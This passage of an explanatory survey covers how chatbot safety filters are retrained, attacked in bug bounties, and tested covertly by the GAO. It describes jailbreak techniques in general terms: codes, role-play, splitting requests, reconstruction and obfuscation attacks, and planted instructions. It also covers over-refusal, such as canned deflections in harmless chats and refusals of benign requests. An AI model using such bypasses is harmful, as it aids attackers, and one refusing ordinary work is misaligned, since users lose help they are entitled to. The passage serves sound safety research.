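| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Users' ratings helped much more when they were used to train a reward model, which then labelled the whole collection. Training directly on the few rated messages reached 85.1% and reduced overlap with the experts' replies, while using a reward model trained on the same kind of rating reached 89.5%. Penalising bad replies barely changed the reward model's score (90.3% to 90.4%) but brought the replies closer to the experts'.

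The scores in the middle column have the same weakness as the 99.9% figure, because the main reward model both selected the training examples and scored the results. Similarity to the experts' replies is an independent check, and the whole procedure raised that score by only 1.24 points out of 100. But a good reply can share few words with an expert's, so this measure may understate the improvement.

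### The retrained safety classifier

Xu and colleagues also used the deployment records to retrain the separate classifier that had determined when BlenderBot 3 should change the subject. They scored it with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3's public conversations | 51.42 | 98.44 |
| Conversations in which crowdworkers provoked a bot | 80.48 | 80.49 |
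| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Crowdworkers' attacks on a classifier | 86.21 | 78.71 |
| Offensive messages written without trying to fool a classifier | 93.64 | 93.84 |

The rise from 51.42 to 98.44 exaggerates the improvement because the original classifier was running during the deployment and had missed every unsafe reply that reached a user. It would score zero on a test made only of those misses, so the test must also include unsafe messages that it could recognise, perhaps some that users wrote. A fair comparison would need conversations that neither classifier had filtered.

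A score of 98.44 is also surprisingly high for a judgement on which people often disagree. The retrained classifier had learned from other messages in the same collection, which reflected the same crowdworkers' standards and covered topics from the same few months. The score measures how well it would have handled messages from autumn 2022, and users a year later may write quite differently.

Xu and colleagues describe performance on the older datasets as unaffected, but the retrained classifier's score on one of them, a set of attacks on a classifier, fell by 7.5 points. Its training data included examples from that set, so the drop wasn't simply due to a lack of such examples. The classifier may have lost some ability to detect carefully disguised insults as it adapted to the public's blunter messages. A developer who tested only on recent failures would not have noticed the loss.

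### How one canned response took over

The researchers also tried baked-in safety, which means training the chatbot itself to be safer so that it needs its filter less often. They used the retrained classifier to find the bot's unsafe replies, replaced them with replies that changed the subject, and trained the small chatbot on the result. The table shows several versions of this experiment. Every row except the first starts from the chatbot trained on good and bad messages. The "hardest" conversations are those in which the original classifier flagged at least 5% of messages and the reward model rated the bot's reply as bad.

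| Training | Replies rated good | Overlap with experts' replies | Safe replies, ordinary conversations | Safe replies, hardest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, small version | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad messages from the deployment | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Plus penalties for unsafe replies | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Plus one canned response | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
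| Plus varied canned responses | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied responses and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| The same, plus penalties for unsafe replies | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

General training on good and bad messages didn't make the chatbot safer. In the hardest conversations it was, if anything, slightly less safe, even though the reward model had learned from safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model scored many other qualities besides safety, and that some of the messages it rated as good were unsafe. Training that only penalised unsafe replies didn't work either. The chatbot often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid on sensitive subjects with too few examples of what to say.

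Training the chatbot to use one canned response in unsafe conversations raised the share of safe replies in the hardest conversations from 59.8% to 99.4%, but the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The same sentence appeared so often in the training data that the chatbot could learn it without learning when it applied. Making that sentence more likely after any message reduces the training loss on all the unsafe conversations. The ordinary replies in the data counteract this, but evidently not enough. The chatbot might then tell a user who asked about gardening that the subject was sensitive. As in the 2020 experiments, the safety score did not reflect this fault.

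The researchers wrote several templates for the response and filled them with a person, place or thing from the user's last message, so the chatbot had to read the message to produce the right words. This brought the quality score back to 87.7%, but the chatbot still changed the subject too often. To teach it when not to, they took safe conversations, attached a canned response to each as an example of a bad reply, and trained on these with the Cringe loss. The quality score returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the hardest conversations were safe.

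These are automatic scores for a small model. The same classifier picked out the unsafe replies for training and later judged the new replies safe, and nobody tried to provoke unsafe replies from the finished versions. The quality results are easier to trust, because errors in the automatic scoring could not explain a fall from 90.4% to 39.7%.

Later experiments with stronger models found the same problem in refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock apology and an explanation of why the request was harmful. They trained several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusal. When trained on an apology followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the requests in one test made up of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It refused, for instance, to explain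 how to blow up a balloon. It answered 71% when trained without the apology, and 80% when trained on explanations that named the particular harm.

Kim and Kim argue that a stock phrase, repeated after every harmful request, becomes attached to alarming words such as "blow up" instead of to the request's meaning. An explanation about counterfeiting or explosives fits only some requests, much as BlenderBot 3x's varied responses fitted only some conversations. The change slightly weakened refusals in one test, where a second model, Mistral-7B, answered none of the harmful requests after training with the apology and 8% after training with specific explanations. On four collections of jailbreaks, though, models trained on explanations alone did about as well as those trained on the full refusal.

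Other work suggests that the problem goes beyond the apology. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training also teaches models to refuse in response to harmless cues that happen to occur in harmful requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small model's probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10% early in safety training. The paper attributes this to the fact that training on one request also changes the model's answers to requests it represents similarly.

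*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a remedy similar to the one for BlenderBot 3x. It adds harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, and trains the model to answer them. The researchers had the model try each request four times and kept one answer that wasn't a refusal. The model refused 17.5% of the time overall, and 9% of the requests produced no answer in four tries. If refusals had been random, nearly every request would have produced one, so the model was consistently refusing certain harmless requests. The procedure drops those requests from training.

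### The full-size chatbot

For the final version, Xu and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter chatbot for three rounds with the Cringe loss. Both the reward model and the retrained safety classifier labelled the messages. The researchers discarded supposedly good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages, and later accepted only labels for which the reward model's confidence was at least 80%. After the first round, they noticed that the reward model did not detect repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added simple rules for both.

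Crowdworkers then judged replies in 213 conversations that the chatbot hadn't trained on. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but there were so few that the difference could be due to chance. Meta also put the new version on its public website. In 957 conversations, users liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They reported 0.07% as inappropriate, down from 0.15%, but reported slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive.

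This is good evidence that the chatbot became better at conversation, because people, rather than the reward model, judged the replies. However, they were crowdworkers and users of the site, the same two groups whose ratings had trained the reward model, so the chatbot may partly have learned those groups' tastes. The evidence on safety is weaker. All 213 conversations were safe until the chatbot replied, so the crowdworkers never saw how it responded to provocation. The claim that BlenderBot 3x is safer in difficult conversations rests mainly on automatic scores for the small versions. Xu and colleagues also describe the large model's training as a continuation of the general experiments and don't mention canned responses, so the human ratings don't test the result for canned responses, which is the most interesting one in the paper.

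### Updating a filter from a few examples

BlenderBot 3x appeared about ten months after the chatbot whose failures it was meant to fix, but a jailbreak can spread online in a day. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of attacks after seeing only one successful example.

In "Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples", researchers took six known kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful requests. The researchers then retrained a classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and on harmless messages from WildChat. On average across three chatbots, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants that the defender hadn't seen, such as the same trick with another disguise,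 succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier trained on copies of the single example, 12% of attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. These worked well on new attacks of the same kinds but lost much more of their effect on the variants, as expected of a filter that matches wording.

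The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than the original. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold to keep refusals at their previous level and took the harmless messages for training and testing from the same collection. They acknowledge that the classifier may have adapted to WildChat. Traffic from another service could produce more false alarms.

The experiment also assumed that the developer finds successful jailbreaks soon after they happen, although BlenderBot 3's users reported very few of its failures. Peng and colleagues add that quick patching suits harms that need many successful attempts. A fix made the next day is too late if a single answer could do great damage.

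Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to find new attacks without waiting for reports. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they disguised the same requests in three ways. Disguised requests look odd, so their filter measures how far each message lies from its training examples. It treats a distant message as a possible new attack and updates a small part of itself. The filter recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and reached its best performance against a new one after a median of two updates, though the slowest took 38. After these updates, its F1 on familiar kinds of message was 85.

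A filter that updates only when a message looks unusual can't adapt to harmful messages that look ordinary. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* when they tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual, so it didn't update. Their own system, which maintains a commercial filter at the Chinese security company Sangfor, combines automatic searches for unfamiliar topics with customers' complaints, internal testing and published research. A person confirms each new threat, partly to keep attackers from feeding the system false examples.

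Once someone has collected about 30 examples of a new threat, language models write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless half includes innocent requests in the same disguise if the threat is a new disguise, or acceptable questions about the same topic if it is a new topic such as gambling. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure of, plus a sample of the rest, and trains a new filter from scratch on these and all earlier examples. It releases the new filter only if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not dropped by more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise it tries further training or writes new examples.

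An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did all the work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training text and handed the problem to staff. It failed because the models that write its examples are also weak in such languages. The system handles only single messages or single exchanges, so it can't yet repair failures that build up over a conversation.

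### Whether a fix covers more than the reported attack

Ming and colleagues tested every version of the filter on all six threats they studied, including those it hadn't yet been trained on. For three of the threats, they also tested it on attacks that other researchers had published and that weren't used in training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
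|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Published attack of the same kind | 74.8 | 74.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Published attack of the same kind | 82.2 | 88.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
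| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Published attack of the same kind | 71.5 | 77.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

Retraining a filter on one attack technique also helps it catch other versions of that technique, but helps much less against different ones. After the update for classical Chinese, the filter scored 94.0 on a published classical Chinese attack it had never trained on, almost as high as on Sangfor's own traffic. Five updates for other threats raised its score on requests in mathematical symbols by about 11 points, and the update for those requests then raised it by another 28. A provider that fixes weaknesses one at a time still has to wait for each new kind of attack to appear.

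Extra training can make a filter slightly worse against attacks that weren't in its training data. During the role-play update, an extra stage of training improved the filter's score on every threat it had already been trained on, but lowered its score on attacks using mathematical symbols, which it had not yet been trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7.

Some of these updates mainly reduced over-blocking. The original filter already caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones. Training on harmless role-play cut that share to under 2% without letting more harmful requests through. Scores on six general safety tests improved, stayed about the same, or declined slightly.

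A fix that relies on storing particular attacks might be easy to evade by rewording them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests this on a defence that compares each message with a store of known jailbreaks. The researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the messages no longer resembled anything in the store. Only 1.4% then succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. Other checks caught most of the reworded attacks, and the rewording may have removed whatever had made them work. But the researchers changed the messages only to get past the store. An attacker who could see which attempts succeeded against the whole system would keep the changes that helped, and so might succeed more than 1.4% of the time.

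Broad fixes have a different weakness, because they also spread the effect of a mistaken report. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) compared ways of teaching a filter from its reported mistakes without retraining it. The tests used simulated reports and covered privacy decisions and harmful tasks for AI agents. Storing individual cases raised the filter's F1 from 81.8 to 89.1, while turning the cases into general rules raised it to 93.6. With the labels reversed on 20% of reports, F1 fell to 86.3 for stored cases and to 85.7 for general rules.

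Kim and colleagues' own method estimates a cautious lower limit for each general rule's accuracy, based on how often the rule has been right and wrong, and doesn't use rules whose limit falls below a threshold. With a 5% margin for error, a rule that has never been wrong gets a limit of about 22% after being right once and about 76% after being right ten times. The method also writes narrower rules for areas where similar cases have different correct answers. It scored 96.2 with accurate reports and 91.7 with a fifth of them reversed. A troll could still get a false rule accepted by supporting it often enough. The simulation didn't test this, because it reversed labels at random.

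Even an accurate report can lead to a repair that blocks too much. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful replies from eight freely available models and tested methods that push a model towards refusal by changing its internal activity as it runs. For each failure, they wrote 19 other versions of the harmful request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, along with ten harmless requests that shared its structure or its alarming words. Some repairs stopped most harmful versions but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. A test of general knowledge did not reveal this problem, because the models' scores hardly changed.

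## Invited attacks on filters in use

Developers can fix only the failures they know about, and users report few. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore invite outsiders to attack their filters before and after release. Bug bounties, a practice from computer security, pay people for the flaws they report. Public challenges are open to anyone, while government testers get closer access under an agreement. Unlike the crowdworkers of 2019 and 2020, many of these attackers are experienced, and one success can earn them tens of thousands of dollars.

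### Why bounties pay for universal jailbreaks

Most of these bounties ask for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic worries about these more than about a single bad reply because making a chemical weapon takes many steps. A person without training would need detailed instructions for almost all of them and couldn't tell which instructions were wrong. A universal jailbreak gives that person the equivalent of a model with no safeguards.

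The researchers' most successful tester got answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker likewise has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This estimate treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and it ignores what the attacker can find elsewhere. It also applies only to novices. An expert who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer, and counting universal jailbreaks gives little idea of how often an expert would get it.

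OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 for getting all ten answered with several prompts.

### Rules that generate training data

Sharma and colleagues base their filter on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed categories keep the filter from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

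The researchers use a language model without safety training to generate questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks. After adding harmless questions from contractors, they train two classifiers on the whole collection. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples, whereas retraining BlenderBot 3 depended on months of public conversations.

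The input classifier checks the user's message. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code that would disguise the reply. The output classifier scores the reply while the chatbot is writing it, so the filter can stop it partway. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

λ*L* + Σₜ *e*(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where *L* is the usual loss for predicting the next token, λ sets its weight, and *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The error *e* is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. If the classifier gives a harmful reply a probability of 0.2 at some token, the error there is 1.61. At 0.9 it is only 0.11.

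When the filter is in use, one high score is enough to stop a reply, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. But training on the highest score can be unstable, because only one token in each reply then affects the result. The researchers therefore start by training on the score at each token and gradually shift to the highest score so far, finishing the shift three-quarters of the way through training.

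### The first bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers for an early version of its filter through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filter blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that the testers worked 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is the bottom of that range. Testers knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

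A language model scored each answer by comparing it with a list of key facts drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had passing answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unprotected model's full level of detail, no report had more than five passing answers, and no tester had passing answers to more than six questions across all their reports.

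The scoring rules were clear, but testers learned to exploit them. The best reports mostly reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or drew out a very long answer that scored points for its length. The scores therefore make some bypasses look more dangerous than they were. Even a model with no protection gave a passing answer to only about 16% of a sample of the testers' prompts, probably because testers had changed the questions so much. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

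Other choices made the filter look stronger. The researchers excluded one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because it relied on a software error, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. A real attacker could still have used that error. Success also required answers to all ten questions, so it depended on the hardest one, which only four reports answered, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

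This version's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot site. The bounty showed that classifiers could resist skilled attackers, but this version refused too many requests for any company to offer it to customers.

### A usable version and a public challenge

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues added many more harmless categories, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. Compared with having no classifiers, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points and computation rose by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. That figure is also for rules covering only chemical weapons, and a filter built the same way with the wider rules from the first bounty refused about 1.74% of traffic.

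According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of a set of machine-written jailbreaks worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The researchers had chosen the thresholds partly by how well the classifiers caught jailbreaks in their own dataset, which may make the classifiers look more effective than they are.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. All 339 passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who gave up before that. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Successful methods included codes, role-play, harmless stand-ins for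 forbidden words, and planted instructions.

Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000. It announced no prizes until the third day, so the filter may have lasted five days partly because some of the most motivated attackers started late. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in a real attack a company could investigate people who repeatedly set off the filter and retrain it.

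### What government testers and later attackers found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test companies' models by voluntary agreement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access than a bounty gives. The testers received filters before release, unprotected models, descriptions of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to one safeguard at a time.

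Invited testers got past early classifiers with planted instructions. They also found codes that hid harmful requests and ways to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and they built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Another universal jailbreak disguised the whole exchange, which led Anthropic to redesign its filter rather than block only that attack.

OpenAI gave the UK institute similar access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, to test protections against biological misuse. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also reports that American testers combined a known technique with two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had thought useless to attackers, and could then take over another user's AI agent half the time.

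*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that Anthropic found in further tests of its own filter. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer harmless text and has the chatbot put it back together. In an obfuscation attack, the chatbot disguises its answer, sometimes so that nobody could understand it without seeing the question. Both exploit the fact that one classifier sees only the question and the other sees only the answer.

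These disguises also make the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but two such attacks cut this to 32.3% and 49%. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less. A bounty on the older design produced 13 high-risk bypasses, each of which got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four got it to answer all eight, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average.

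### Rebuilding the filter

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. A code word that looks harmless in the reply is easier to recognise beside the message that defined it. The new design used 50% more compute, because a larger model checked every reply.

To reduce computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, as OpenAI does, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier never blocks anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody. This arrangement and other engineering improvements cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

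The final version uses a probe for the first check. A probe is a simple formula that reads the chatbot's own activations:

*p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*).

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* holds a learned weight for each of them, *b* is a learned constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The chatbot already computes the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, it takes about 1/20,000 as much per token as a small separate model.

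A reply can begin harmlessly and become dangerous later, but its training label covers the whole text, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error by exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's raw score before σ. A token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2, so the probe can give a harmless opening low scores with almost no penalty. Averaging scores over 16 tokens also keeps a single odd word from flagging a reply.

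When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier checks the exchange. The filter then bases its decision on a combined score, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

The table compares the four designs. High-risk bypasses come from bounties, and refusals from ordinary traffic.

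| Design | Computing cost (old filter = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

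The fall in extra computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final filter adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the January 2025 version. Its claim about refusals is less convincing. It describes the final filter's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the older figure was measured with different rules and a different model. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop was about a third, and the design before the final one refused fewer requests than the final one did. At 0.05%, a person who sends 20 messages a day would have one blocked about every 100 days on average. Scientists would probably have messages blocked more often, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

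The evidence suggests that the final filter is harder to beat, but it is limited because there were so few bypasses. Even if the final filter were no stronger than the old one, it would have had at most one of the 14 bypasses about 15% of the time. The bounties also used different questions and rewards, and the filters guarded different chatbots. The tests on stored exchanges also support the redesign, but the attackers in those exchanges had never faced the new filter.

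Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. That result is still consistent with a true rate of about one per 580 hours, and an organised group could put in that much time. The outcome also depends on who attacks. Participants in the bounty on the previous design found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found several with substantial effort and automated tools.

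### Results from 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses a probe and a classifier to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic wanted universal jailbreaks to take enough time and resources to find that it could respond before anyone used them widely. It didn't expect the filter to be unbreakable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two bounties run with the security company Gray Swan. Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself, while those in the public one attacked similar safeguards around a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

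The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, it produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal one. The private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes another test in which Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even when an outside partner applied 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

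The UK institute got further with a new technique. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably to the end of a long one. The institute cautions that these were interim results and that the time taken doesn't measure the filter's strength. Even so, the results are a reason not to judge a filter by how many hours bounty hunters have spent on it.

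Even a narrow bypass can have large consequences. Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also mistakenly flags more routine programming.

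The dispute led Anthropic to draft a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic says the scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 even if it works on many tasks, so universality alone no longer determines severity.

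Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, since a universal one that is hard to find might not count as critical. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, looked for universal jailbreaks and found none in about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. But in four sessions its testers obtained working exploits by splitting the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts. Splitting up the work hid its purpose, as in the earlier cases from Iran and Yemen, while testers who stated their real aim were blocked. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone, but doesn't report testing this.

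### Current terms and who decides

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the company's questions about biological threats. The maximum was $15,000 and then $25,000 in earlier programmes. Participants accepted into the current programme can attack a free copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, protected by the filters in use at the time. Anthropic has also opened a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

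In July, OpenAI doubled its reward for biology jailbreaks to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The test for GPT-5.5, the previous model, required a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that got answers to all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that they would do more damage with newer models.

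Bounties attract skilled people but give them little reason to look beyond the questions that earn a reward. In the first bounty, testers were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so few had reason to push further. Applicants also choose to take part, and Anthropic selected the first group partly for their ethical judgement. People who want a weapon may have more time, different expertise and no need to follow the rules.

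The companies also write both the rules that train the filter and the questions that test it. If they overlook a danger in the rules, they may well leave it out of the test too. Anthropic pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion". It also rejected a claimed bypass of Fable 5 from a researcher who had not taken part in its tests. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the researcher's examples came from another model and the rest contained only public information.

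Outsiders can rarely check such judgements, because participants in both companies' programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to publish the questions or any jailbreak, even one that has already been fixed, without the company's permission. Secrecy keeps effective attacks away from people who would use them, but it also prevents other researchers from testing whether a repair works.

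## Covert tests and published incidents

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Unlike invited testers, who accept a company's terms and investigate the questions it sets, they posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four platforms gave the investigators information that could help an attacker.

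### The GAO tests

GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four platforms and tested each once. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to a scenario in which an attack on the electricity grid was meant to cause economic damage. The investigators used the consumer versions available at the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

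The tests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspension. The investigators got past them with common bypass techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO called the plans "largely viable", though they contained some errors and GAO left some instructions untested for safety reasons. GAO judged whether the information would help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

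Some of the companies acted only after investigators had read the chatbots' answers. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of earlier conversations, and GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or faults. A suspension can still hinder someone who needs to keep using the chatbot, as the rocket developers in Yemen did, unless they open a new account.

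GAO withheld its prompts, its bypass methods and the name of the platform behind each result. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. Secrecy makes the tests harder for attackers to copy, but it means readers can't judge how much skill the bypasses took, and even a widely known technique can take a lot of practice to use well.

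### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that the platforms had faced different scenarios, so nobody could rank them. GAO agreed, and accepted that four trials were too few for statistical significance. Even if only half of such attempts succeeded, all four would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, not how often they would succeed. One success on each platform is enough to show that its safeguards could fail.

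Anthropic's second objection was that GAO had no baseline and so couldn't measure uplift, meaning how much a chatbot adds to what a person could do without it. Much of the information may have been available through a web search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Yet its summary of the findings says that the platforms put together plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". Without a controlled comparison, that claim is the investigators' judgement. To test it, researchers could give one group a chatbot and web search and another group only web search, then have experts score the plans without knowing who wrote them.

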